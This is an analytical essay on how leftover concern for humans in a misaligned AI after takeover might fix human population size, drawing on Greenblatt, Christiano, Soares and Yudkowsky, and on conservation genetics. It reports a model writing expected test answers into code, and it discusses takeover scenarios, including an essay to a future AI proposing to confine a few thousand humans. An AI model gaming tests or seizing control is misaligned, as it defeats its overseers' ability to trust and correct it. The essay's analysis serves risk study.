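# Which Kinds of Leftover AI Concern for Humans Would Fix the Size of the Human Population

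## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of AI risk, leftover concern for humans is a weak preference about human beings that an AI still holds after it has taken control of the world for reasons of its own. Most writing on the subject asks whether such a preference would keep anyone alive. How many people it would keep alive is a separate question, and the answer depends on what exactly the AI prefers. One AI might want humans to exist, much as many people want pandas to exist without having a view on how many, and it could stop at ten thousand people. Another might want there to be many humans and go on to support trillions. Both AIs care a little about humanity in the ordinary sense, and the numbers are meant as illustrations, rather than forecasts, of how much the results of two weak and superficially similar preferences can differ.

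### Misalignment, takeover and leftover concern

An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from what its developers and users intended. Small cases are already familiar. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model would write the expected answers to a programmer's tests straight into the code instead of solving the problem.

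The large case is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list among the risks from malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. They define it as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. The possible outcomes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity, both lasting indefinitely.

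Takeover is the narrower event in which the AI itself ends up in charge. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt reserves the word for cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, rather than acquire it through deals with humans that the AIs then largely honour. On the podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40 percent. The question of human population size arises only if a misaligned AI has also gained effective control of the world, so from here on "misaligned AI" means one that has.

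If such an AI has no reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for energy and material. Even a weak reason might prevent this, because sparing people would use only a tiny share of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

Leftover concern is one such reason, but an AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, sees serving as caretakers as the only realistic way for people to survive alongside a superintelligence built around a single task. That AI would keep as many people as the maintenance required, and only until machines did the work better. An AI might also spare humans because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet, would give it something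 in return. Leftover concern differs from both because the number of people depends on the AI's own preference, rather than on the work to be done or on the other party to the trade.

"Weak" concern can mean two things. In a reply under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected that caring slightly about humans does not imply spending a slight percentage of one's resources on them. Greenblatt answered that slight caring, in the post, meant being willing to spend somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A concern like that has a fixed share, meaning that the AI spends a set fraction of its resources on humans, however large those resources are. The reader had in mind a concern with a fixed exchange rate, which the AI trades off against its other aims at a set rate. If those other aims always offer a better use for the resources, the AI spends nothing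 on humans.

### The dispute over whether any concern would survive

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, considers some leftover concern quite plausible. He reasons that humans, the only powerful minds anyone has observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want, enough by his estimate to spend more than a millionth of their resources on it, and that AI developers train their systems to imitate humans and to treat them kindly. Greenblatt puts the chance that a misaligned AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 percent, but that figure includes motivation that comes from what others offer the AI in return, as well as leftover concern.

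Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect no AI concern for humans that would do people much good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that an AI may acquire several humanlike preferences, but deny that this amounts to having human values to a small degree. To leave people well off, the AI would have to care about them in just the right way. They think this is unlikely, and expect the AI's other preferences to distort any concern that came close. They also don't think an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170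 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

These positions are far apart. A reader who found the shape of Greenblatt's argument reasonable commented under the Redwood Research post that the chance of the AI having any motive to spare humans was at most 10 to 15 percent, and gave only about 1 percent to preferences that the AI picks up in training. All of these numbers are guesses with no model behind them. But Soares has conceded to Christiano that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences, and did so in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. So the sceptics, too, can ask what would happen to human numbers if some concern survived, and everything that follows assumes that some does.

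### Four forms of concern

Three symbols help to distinguish the forms of concern. N is the number of people, w is the welfare of each person (or the mean where people differ), and c is the amount of resources each person uses, in food, space and energy. For an upload, a person's mind run as software after a brain scan, c would probably be far lower than for a person with a body. A larger c usually raises w, at least up to a point.

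- An existence concern is a preference that there be humans at all, and any N above some minimum meets it.
- A concern for living people is a preference about the particular people who are alive when the AI takes over, roughly 8 billion if that happened today.
- A number concern is a preference that N be larger, or that it keep rising.
- An average-welfare concern is a preference that w be high, whatever N happens to be.

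These preferences can rank the same outcomes quite differently. Take three invented outcomes, with welfare on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Outcome | N | w | People alive at the takeover | Form that ranks it highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small, comfortable reserve | 10,000 | 9 | Nearly all dead | Average-welfare concern |
| The present population, spared | 8 billion | 6 | All alive | Concern for living people |
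| A vast new population, grown from stored DNA | 1 trillion | 5 | All dead | Number concern |

An existence concern has no favourite here, because humans exist in every row.

Much of the published argument is about only one of these forms. Christiano writes about kindness towards weak agents who already exist. Greenblatt mainly estimates deaths among people now living, and the Redwood Research notes exclude humans whom an AI might create later with no real link to the present population. By Greenblatt's definition, the trillion people in the bottom row would come after an extinction. Yet that row is the best of the three under a number concern, and it satisfies an existence concern. A probability that "the AI cares a little", given for one form of concern, therefore can't be applied to another without further argument.

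### Floors and caps

A population floor is a number below which the AI's concern would go unsatisfied. A population cap is an upper limit on human numbers that the AI enforces or brings about. A floor does not imply a cap. If 10,000 people are enough to satisfy the AI's preference, 10 billion people satisfy it too, so the preference by itself gives the AI a reason to prevent the population from falling below 10,000 but no reason to prevent it from rising.

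The floor becomes a cap if each further person uses resources that the AI wants for something else. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky explain why an AI would want those resources. Some preferences can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not stockpile canisters. Other preferences, such as the desire for wealth or for a better world, are much harder to satisfy, and a single insatiable aim would give an AI a use for every resource within reach. Leaving humans alone would then take some resources away from that aim, though fairly few. An existence concern resembles the need for oxygen, so an AI with that concern would cap the population only if it also had aims that resemble the desire for wealth.

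A small model makes the step explicit. Suppose the AI attaches a value B to the existence of humans and receives all of it once N reaches 10,000. Supporting one more person uses up c, which the AI could have spent on its other aims. Call the value that it gives up in this way k, the marginal cost of a person, and treat k as constant for simplicity. The net value to the AI of keeping N people is then

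B − kN, if N is at least 10,000

−kN, if N is smaller.

If k is zero, 10,000 people and 10 billion people are equally good. If k is even slightly above zero, 10,000 is better than any larger number, because B stays the same while k times the population is a million times higher for 10 billion people. The minimum population is then also the maximum. If 10,000k exceeds B, the AI's concern is real but too weak, and it keeps nobody.

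A cost does not produce a cap by itself either. Suppose instead that the AI gains a fixed value b from every person, no matter how many there already are. The net value becomes (b − k)N. When b is larger than k, every added person increases this value, so the AI keeps adding people until its resources run out or k rises to b. A cap needs both a cost and a preference under which, beyond some N, one more person is worth less to the AI than k.

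The term k can include danger to the AI as well as the use of food and land. Soares and Yudkowsky point out in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI may regard humans as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. If that danger grows with the number of people, it adds to k, as their energy use does. But perhaps a thousand engineers are as dangerous as a billion people. Then the danger hardly varies with N, and it gives the AI a reason to keep people away from advanced computers (or to keep no people) but no reason to prefer a small population to a large one.

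An AI can also cap the population without choosing a number. If it sets aside a fixed stock of land and energy for people and never adds to it, N cannot exceed that stock divided by c. A stock that supports 10 billion people at one level of consumption supports 5 billion who each use twice as much. The AI may have no opinion on how people divide the stock between larger numbers and better lives.

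Where there is a floor and no cap, birth rates, wars and people's own decisions determine N, rather than the AI's concern. An AI that has a floor of 10,000 and loses nothing from additional people would let a population of 10 billion double. It would also let that population shrink, and would step in only when about 10,000 people were left.

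## How much a weak concern can buy

How many people an AI with a weak concern for humans would keep alive depends on whether it gives that concern a fixed share of its resources or trades it off against its other aims at a fixed rate. Two AIs might both slightly prefer that humans survive, yet the one with the fixed share could support billions of people while the other supported none.

### Shares and prices

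Let R be the AI's total resources and h the part it spends on humans. Under a fixed exchange rate, a unit of resources spent on humans is worth some constant a to the AI, and a unit spent on its other aims is worth 1. The total value is

a·h + (R − h).

If a is 0.01, every unit the AI moves from humans to its other aims raises the total, so the best h is zero. This is true for any R, so an AI that became a billion times richer would still spend nothing on humans.

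Now suppose that spending has diminishing returns on both sides, so that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of value. The natural logarithm, ln, has this property. With a weight s on humans and 1 − s on everything else, the total is

s·ln(h) + (1 − s)·ln(R − h).

This is largest when s/h equals (1 − s)/(R − h), which gives h = sR. An AI that places a weight of one billionth on humans therefore gives them one billionth of its resources, and that amount grows in proportion to the AI's wealth.

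There is also a mixed case, where spending on humans has diminishing returns and spending on the other aims does not. The total is s·ln(h) + (R − h), and the best h is s, which does not grow with R. Such an AI would not abandon people as it got richer, but a population living on that fixed amount would reach a limit and stay there.

### Peaches and apples

The reader who objected to Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover in September 2025 was thinking of an exchange rate. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just eats peaches, and doesn't buy apples 1 percent of the time. Even someone with a modest taste for variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, and would never buy apples if apples ranked tenth. The reader applied this to Earth: if preserving it means giving up one galaxy the AI could have colonised, that galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but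 it still contains a hundred billion stars. An AI that places a fixed value on Earth compares it with those stars, however small a fraction of the total they are.

Greenblatt denied relying on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. An AI that cared slightly, as Greenblatt used the phrase, would still give humans a billionth of its resources after learning that it had far more than it had thought, whereas the reader was describing only a slight preference. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cares purely about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep humans, but said that people often care about other things too, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader still thought that caring by giving a fixed share described humans, and minds made up of several bargaining drives, much better than it described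 a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

People do seem to divide their spending among many goals rather than put it all into the best one. In a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Yudkowsky used Bernard Arnault as his example of a rich man who would not hand over $77. According to a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, or roughly 0.1 percent of his wealth.

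But a share also has to reach the right recipient. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible things. A share meant for weak creatures in general would also have other claimants. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* imagined the AI's own predecessors each asking for an Earth. Another thought a pension was a better comparison than a gift. In this version, Arnault has seized a company that earned its founder $77 a year and built it up to $170 billion a year, and the founder asks to keep the $77. Most people would find that request harder to refuse than a stranger's, but the difference would matter only to an AI that cares who was there first, not to one that cares only about the final arrangement of matter.

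The reader's conclusion holds only if at least one of the AI's other aims keeps its full value at cosmic scale, and the AI weighs humans against that aim on a common measure, giving them too little weight to win. Yudkowsky argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different preferences, at least one is probably insatiable, meaning it can always gain a little from one more unit of energy.

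Greenblatt's conclusion holds if all the AI's large aims have diminishing returns, or if the AI's concern limits what it is willing to do to people. These conditions affect human numbers differently. With diminishing returns, the budget for humans grows as the AI gains resources, as in h = sR. A limit such as a reluctance to kill stays the same however many resources the AI has, and it doesn't require the AI to support any additional births.

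Developers might be able to influence which of these cases applies. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs so that extra resources are worth less and less to them, whatever their final aims turn out to be. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If that disposition survived a takeover and applied to galaxies as well as dollars, the AI's other aims would compete less with a weak concern for humans. But a disposition learned on small sums seems unlikely to meet both conditions.

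### What sparing people costs

Keeping humans alive would take little energy. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky estimate that a person needs around 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and 800 gigawatts is roughly one part in 200,000 of that. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that these amounts are negligible but still expect the AI to refuse. They write that it would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power, which amounts to a fixed exchange rate.

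Time is the larger sacrifice. To keep people alive through its industrial expansion, the AI must either slow down or move them to safety first. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and adds that someone who shares Soares's and Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI will develop should expect a delay of hours or days.

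Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, a paper on the physical limits facing spacefaring civilisations, Ord (2021) calculates that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion for each year of waiting. The fraction is nearly the same for any travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, which is consistent with Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth".

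At Ord's rate, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could wait about five years, and one willing to give up a trillionth could wait less than two days. So an AI at the generous end of Greenblatt's range could easily wait a month for people, but one at the stingy end could not. The stingy AI might still keep humans as uploads, since Greenblatt thinks that keeping them only in that form could take about a trillionth of resources, or even less.

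In absolute terms, the same delays look enormous. Ord puts the loss at three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. A one-month delay therefore loses a quarter of a galaxy. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is 25 billion stars, about three for every person now alive.

An AI that values human lives at a fixed exchange rate would accept that loss only if it valued the lives more. A commenter on the Redwood Research post made up an example in which the AI loses 1 unit of value for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it holds. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad for the AI as losing 8 million stars. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to spare them, but would give them only what they needed to live. On the figures above, however, about 10,000 stars are lost each second, so a delay of roughly a quarter of an hour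 would lose 8 million. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each life at about 3,000 units. The example's numbers are invented and predict nothing, but they show how intuition can mislead here. A concern that looks generous when compared with a single solar system can be thousands of times too weak to justify losing a month's worth of galaxies.

The AI could also lose nothing by delaying. Ord argues that a year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of reaching the launch date, by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might well wait for reasons like these, and it could move people to safety in the meantime without further loss.

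Greenblatt lists three situations in which a small motivation would fail even though acting on it would use few resources in the long run, and gives them a combined chance of about 20 percent. The AI may be impatient, so that a month's delay matters far more to it than the resulting loss of galaxies would suggest. Several AIs may be racing for territory, with none able to spare anything. Or the AI may never get around to acting on the motivation, just as large human organisations seldom pursue tiny goals unrelated to their main business. Christiano considers a contest between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total the AIs will eventually own, but it can change the fastest AI's share.

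### Fixed costs and costs per person

The size of the population depends less on the total cost of keeping people than on how much each additional person adds to it. We can write the cost of keeping N people as F + kN, where k is the marginal cost of a person, as before, and F is the AI's fixed cost of keeping anyone at all.

Leaving Earth intact is nearly all F. The AI must build its industry elsewhere, which Greenblatt thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm), it must also leave a gap for Earth's light. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a gap that follows Earth doesn't stay open by itself. They add that the collectors' heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The AI would have to give up the same sunlight, accept the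 same delay and maintain the same gap whether Earth had 10,000 people or 8 billion.

Shelters and space habitats have a substantial k from the start. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* distinguished caring a little from caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay $1 for a person's survival. On a living planet that might suffice, because air is already available. Once industry is taking the planet apart, air, food and a protected place to live must all be manufactured, and $1 doesn't cover them. Collecting people also takes time. If gathering 8 billion people into shelters takes a month and gathering a tenth of them takes a tenth of a month, each person adds to the delay, which loses the AI about three stars per person.

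Greenblatt thinks an AI would have to give up the most to keep humans alive by preserving Earth, less by building shelters, and least by uploading them. Once an AI has preserved Earth, letting another billion people live there takes almost nothing more, so it has little reason to cap the population below what the planet supports. But an AI that chose shelters in order to give up less could save even more by housing fewer people, so it has a reason to limit the population, at least while it is building the shelters. That reason may weaken later. Greenblatt thinks that for a patient AI with no special preference for nearby resources, giving humans an entire star in the long run would be a negligible sacrifice compared with the initial delay.

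Guarding people adds to k, though perhaps not much. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that several superintelligent AI police for every human, who could double as staff for the habitat, would add little to the energy the humans themselves use. Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier than watching them well enough to stop them building a rival AI. If the danger of a rival AI hardly depends on how many people there are, guarding against it belongs in F, and could make F larger than a weak concern would justify.

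The resources each person needs matter most in the first months or years after an AI takes over, when its economy is about the size of ours today. Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power. The bodies of 8 billion people use 0.8 trillion watts, nearly 7 percent of that. If the AI spends only a small fraction of its current resources on humans, most people may die before it is rich enough for their upkeep to be trivial. A patient AI would see that even 7 percent for a year or two is a tiny part of everything it will ever own, and could support people before it becomes rich.

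### A billionth of the Sun

Suppose the AI has got through the early period, controls the whole output of the Sun and uses a billionth of it for humans. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humans would get 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts. At 100 watts each, that would meet the bodily energy needs of 3.8 quadrillion (3.8 × 10¹⁵) people, nearly half a million times the present population.

The figure of 100 watts leaves out almost everything that keeps a person alive apart from the energy in their food. It allows nothing for growing that food, for heating and air, or for building the places where people live. The number falls quickly as the allowance becomes more realistic:

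| Power per person | What the allowance covers | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | The body's own energy | 3.8 quadrillion |
| 1,500 watts | Humanity's present use of power, averaged | 250 trillion |
| 10,000 watts | Light for crops, if they store 1 percent of it as food | 38 trillion |
| 22 million watts | All of Earth's sunlight, divided among 8 billion people | 18 billion |

The bottom row describes people who live as they do now, on a planet with oceans, forests and weather. A billionth of the Sun's output would light only about 2.2 planets like Earth. The same energy could support either 18 billion people or 200,000 times as many, depending on how much of a natural world each person gets. The calculation also leaves out the matter needed to house them. Quadrillions of people could not live on Earth, so the AI would have to build habitats out of asteroids or planets that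 it could use for something else.

The budget also depends on the total from which the billionth is taken. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* pointed out that the AI would own the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun, which makes Earth's sunlight a far smaller part of its wealth than one part in 2.2 billion. Ord estimates the power available in the reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. A billionth of that is about the output of the Milky Way, and even a trillionth equals the output of a hundred million Suns. At that scale, energy would not limit human numbers for a very long time, and the AI could use it for more people, better lives for existing people, or something else that it associates with humans.

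## Concern that humanity exists

An AI that wanted only for humans to exist would have little use for a budget of that size. It would need some minimum number of people, and its concern would give it no reason to support more. Of the four forms of concern, this one leads most directly to a small, fixed population. How small depends mainly on how long the AI wants humanity to last and how sure it wants to be that humanity will last that long.

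### A preference shaped like a step

If M is the minimum, the concern's value is zero for any population below M and B for any population of M or more. As in the earlier example with a minimum of 10,000, any marginal cost k above zero makes M the best number for the AI to keep, if it keeps anyone. With the fixed cost F included, the AI keeps exactly M people if B is larger than F + kM, and otherwise nobody. The strength of the concern therefore affects whether the AI keeps anyone, but not how many people it keeps if it does.

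The AI is indifferent to numbers above M only if k is zero, which requires a place where additional people take nothing from the AI. The obvious place is an intact Earth, but Earth also has by far the largest F. An AI that needs only M people can put them in a small habitat and use the planet for something else. An existence concern therefore gives the AI a reason to avoid the one arrangement in which it wouldn't mind a large population. The AI would leave Earth alone only if it had some further reason to, or if it believed that humans could not last anywhere else.

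### Sloths and zoo animals

An online essay written as advice to a future AI, and opposed to preserving most of humanity, reaches the same result by analogy. The essayist is replying to an article that urges AIs to spare people because people might turn out to be useful later. The essayist grants that an AI could want a sample of humans for this reason, but points out that conserving three-toed sloths doesn't take a billion sloths. A few thousand would do. Nor would a few thousand humans need a planet. The essayist would house them in an O'Neill cylinder, a large rotating space habitat, which saves the AI from hauling things in and out of Earth's gravity and lets it shut off life support if the occupants rebel. (The essayist also thinks billions of people would be dangerous to an AI, which is a reason for a cap whatever the AI's concern looks like.)

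The motive here is usefulness rather than concern, but the same arithmetic applies, since one more specimen is worth little once the sample can sustain itself. The essay gives no calculation for "a few thousand", and the analogy is weaker than it looks. Nobody cuts a common wild species down to a few thousand animals just because that many would keep it in existence. Wild sloths take up very little that conservationists want for other purposes, so k is close to zero, and many people care about individual sloths as well as the species.

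Zoos are a better match, because every extra animal needs an enclosure, food and a keeper's time. Zoo breeding programmes aim for set population sizes. According to Zoos' Print, conservation biologists recommend that a captive population be large enough to retain 90 percent of the source species' genetic diversity for 100 years. Saint Louis Zoo's *Species Survival Plans* describes how coordinators decide which animals to pair and how they restrict breeding by animals that already have many offspring. Lincoln Park Zoo's *Population Management Guidelines* (2020) lists a Reproductive Management Center among its contacts, with an email address for contraception.

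Some conservationists go further than contraception. *What is the value of a species?*, by a former conservationist, gives the example of killing deer to protect plant diversity and quotes a prominent colleague's view that "saving individual animals should always come second to saving species". The writer shares the intuition that species matter but has failed since 2019 to find an argument for it. People can evidently care sincerely that a species exists, devote their careers to it, and still treat most individuals as surplus. An AI with the same attitude might keep humans healthy and safe but decide which of them could have children.

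Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would acquire an attitude like this. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the human urge to preserve nature as a contingent and selective quirk. People rally to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed. They add that many people would happily alter parasites whose larvae eat their hosts alive, and that an AI might likewise preserve a breed of humans with music or loneliness edited out. The M people would then be different, but the AI would have the same reason to stop at M.

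### Valuing humanity as such

Philosophers asking why human extinction would be bad have worked out more careful versions of the attitude. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen starts by observing that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct. The difference seems to be that others will survive them, and the puzzle is why that should matter so much.

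*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two explanations of why humanity's survival matters. The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives that are ever lived. The second is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (has final value), and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response. Frick is writing about human obligations and does not propose a population size, but the two explanations have different implications for it. Someone who accepts only the first wants as many happy people as possible, while someone who accepts only the second has reason to keep humanity going but no reason to make it larger than its survival requires.

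Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that views of this second kind inevitably conflict with the welfare of future people. If everyone born from now on would lead a miserable life, their welfare would count against continuing humanity, while the value of humanity's existence would still count in favour. This conflict is awkward for a human philosopher, but an AI concerned only with humanity's existence would not face it, because it places no value on welfare. It would keep its M people however badly their lives went.

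On such a view, each person is worth B multiplied by the amount by which that person raises the chance that humanity survives. That amount is practically zero among 8 billion people but could be large among a few hundred. James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, describes a similar kind of value in animals. A member of a valuable species has what James calls progenitive value, which is its value as a means of preserving the species, mainly through having offspring. This value tends to rise steeply as the species becomes rarer. James derives it from each animal's usefulness to the species, whereas the philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that members of a species matter less in themselves as they grow numerous.

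Progenitive value depends on more than headcount. *Rarity and Endangerment* describes an imaginary population of 99 male Javan rhinos and one female. If she dies, rhinos become rarer, yet each male's progenitive value falls because none of them can produce young. M is therefore the size of a well-chosen group. An AI choosing survivors on these grounds would favour young, fertile and unrelated people, and old people would be among the first it left out.

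The step also requires specifying how far ahead the AI looks, which makes a great difference to M. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. People reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work, but that wish is local and personal. An AI that reasoned this way might keep nobody, since humans have already existed and nothing can undo that. James takes a middle position, treating the loss of the Javan rhino within 50 years as clearly bad while being less sure about its loss ten million years from now.

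The size of M also depends on what the AI means by humanity. Finneron-Burns suggests in *'Humanity'* that most people, when pressed, treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts, rather than as simply all living humans. An AI with a richer idea like this might want to keep human cultures as well as human bodies. If it wanted a community of 5,000 speakers for each of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, M would be 35 million. The preference would still be a step, so the AI would have no reason to support any more people than that.

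### The biological minimum

If the AI wants only a biologically lasting human population, conservation biology offers some figures. The best known come from the 50/500 rule, which dates from 1980 and is stated in effective population sizes (Nₑ). A population with an Nₑ of 50 loses genetic variation as fast as an idealised population of 50 would, however many animals it actually contains. An Nₑ of 50 is supposed to protect a population from the harm of inbreeding in the short term, and an Nₑ of 500 is supposed to preserve its ability to adapt in the long term.

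Biologists disagree about whether these numbers are high enough. In 2014, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook proposed doubling them to 100 and 1,000. According to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, the 100 is meant to limit the loss of fitness to 10 percent over five generations. Others maintain that 50/500 is sufficient, as *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* notes in a discussion of British otters. Hardly any livestock breeds reach 1,000. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* puts the effective size of Swedish Mountain cattle at around 130. The breed's survival suggests that a managed population can last for a while below the long-term threshold, though it can't show what happens over thousands of years.

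Actual populations have to be larger than effective ones. Corey Bradshaw, one of the three who proposed the doubling, explains in ConservationBytes' *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) that biologists count, on average, five to ten individuals for every effective one. The revised thresholds therefore correspond to 500 to 1,000 individuals in the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 in the long term.

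A standard formula from population genetics shows why the time horizon matters. The share of genetic variation that remains after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

With an Nₑ of 50, a population loses 1 percent of its variation in each generation. With 500 it loses a tenth of a percent. Taking a human generation as 25 years gives these shares:

| Effective size | After 100 years (4 generations) | After 1,000 years (40 generations) | After 10,000 years (400 generations) |
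|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

A population ten times as large keeps the same share of its genetic diversity for ten times as long. Humans could easily meet the zoo standard of keeping 90 percent for 100 years with an effective population size (Nₑ) of about 20, because a century covers only four human generations. Keeping 90 percent for 10,000 years takes an Nₑ of about 1,900, and for a million years about 190,000.

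The formula leaves out mutation, which slowly creates new variation, so these figures exaggerate the losses over very long periods. It also covers only the case where the population's keepers choose the parents and do nothing else. An AI could freeze eggs and sperm from today's population and use them ten thousand years later, or restore lost variants by editing the DNA of embryos. For an AI capable of that, genetics hardly limits how small the living population can be.

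Small populations also die out through bad luck, such as disease, a run of bad years or too few births of one sex. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) collected published estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species and adjusted them to a common standard, a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be about 1,000 years. The median was 4,169 individuals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3,577 to 5,129. For the 95 mammal species, the median was 3,876.

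The answer depends on the standard for survival. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, 2006) estimated a median minimum viable population of 1,377 individuals across 1,198 species, but it required only a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years. It also used a different method, so the looser standard may not explain the whole gap. A later review by the same group and Richard Frankham, *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, concludes that a population generally needs thousands of individuals rather than hundreds.

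So the essayist's figure of a few thousand sloths agrees quite well with the biology, at least for wild animals. It is less clear that the figure applies to people kept by an AI. Traill and colleagues found that body weight, generation length, fertility and other traits did little to predict a species' minimum population, and they concluded that there is no simple short-cut to the figure for any one species. A capable AI could also prevent much of what kills small wild populations, so a human population with reliable food and excellent medicine would presumably need fewer than 4,000 people to have the same chance of lasting.

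### Crews for voyages between the stars

Research on generation ships, spacecraft on which many generations would live and die, comes closer to the case of humans in an artificial habitat. Published estimates of the minimum population range from about 100 people to tens of thousands.

At the low end, Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri b, a planet orbiting the star nearest to the Sun. Their program follows each passenger year by year, with random deaths, infertility and pairings, and a disaster in year 2500 kills 30 percent of the crew. They allowed no inbreeding. A starting crew of 50 succeeded in about half of the simulated voyages, and a crew of 98 succeeded in all 100. But 100 successes can't rule out a true failure rate of 2 or 3 percent, far more than an AI that badly wanted humanity to survive would accept.

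The number of births mattered more than the size of the starting crew. When women had two children on average, with no adjustment for conditions on the ship, a crew of 14,000 died out around year 1,300 because two children per woman didn't make up for infertility and early deaths. The smaller crews survived because the simulation adjusted births every year. While the population was below 90 percent of the ship's capacity of 500, women had three children on average. Once it reached 90 percent, nobody could conceive until enough people had died.

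The 98 people are therefore founders, and the population that made the journey was around 450. The ship could hold no more, so a strict cap on numbers helped keep the population alive. An AI that kept humans in a habitat of fixed size would need a similar rule. The number of founders could be quite different from the number the AI went on to maintain, and the larger number determines how much the AI gives up.

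The anthropologist John Moore had earlier estimated 150 to 180 people. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith considers even a few hundred much too low. For a voyage of only 150 years, or five generations, Smith finds that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough and recommends 40,000, of whom 23,400 would form the effective population. In Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), Smith says that even 10,000 could survive a bad epidemic and still arrive with reasonable diversity.

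Smith's voyage is shorter but needs 400 times as many people, because Smith allows for mutation, genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants) and at least one severe catastrophe, and wants the crew to arrive in good health with most of its genetic diversity. Marin and Beluffi leave out mutation and drift, and so describe their 98 as a lower limit. Smith's figure is the safer guide for keepers with today's technology. An AI that could repair genomes and prevent epidemics might manage with a number closer to Marin and Beluffi's.

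### Insurance against accidents

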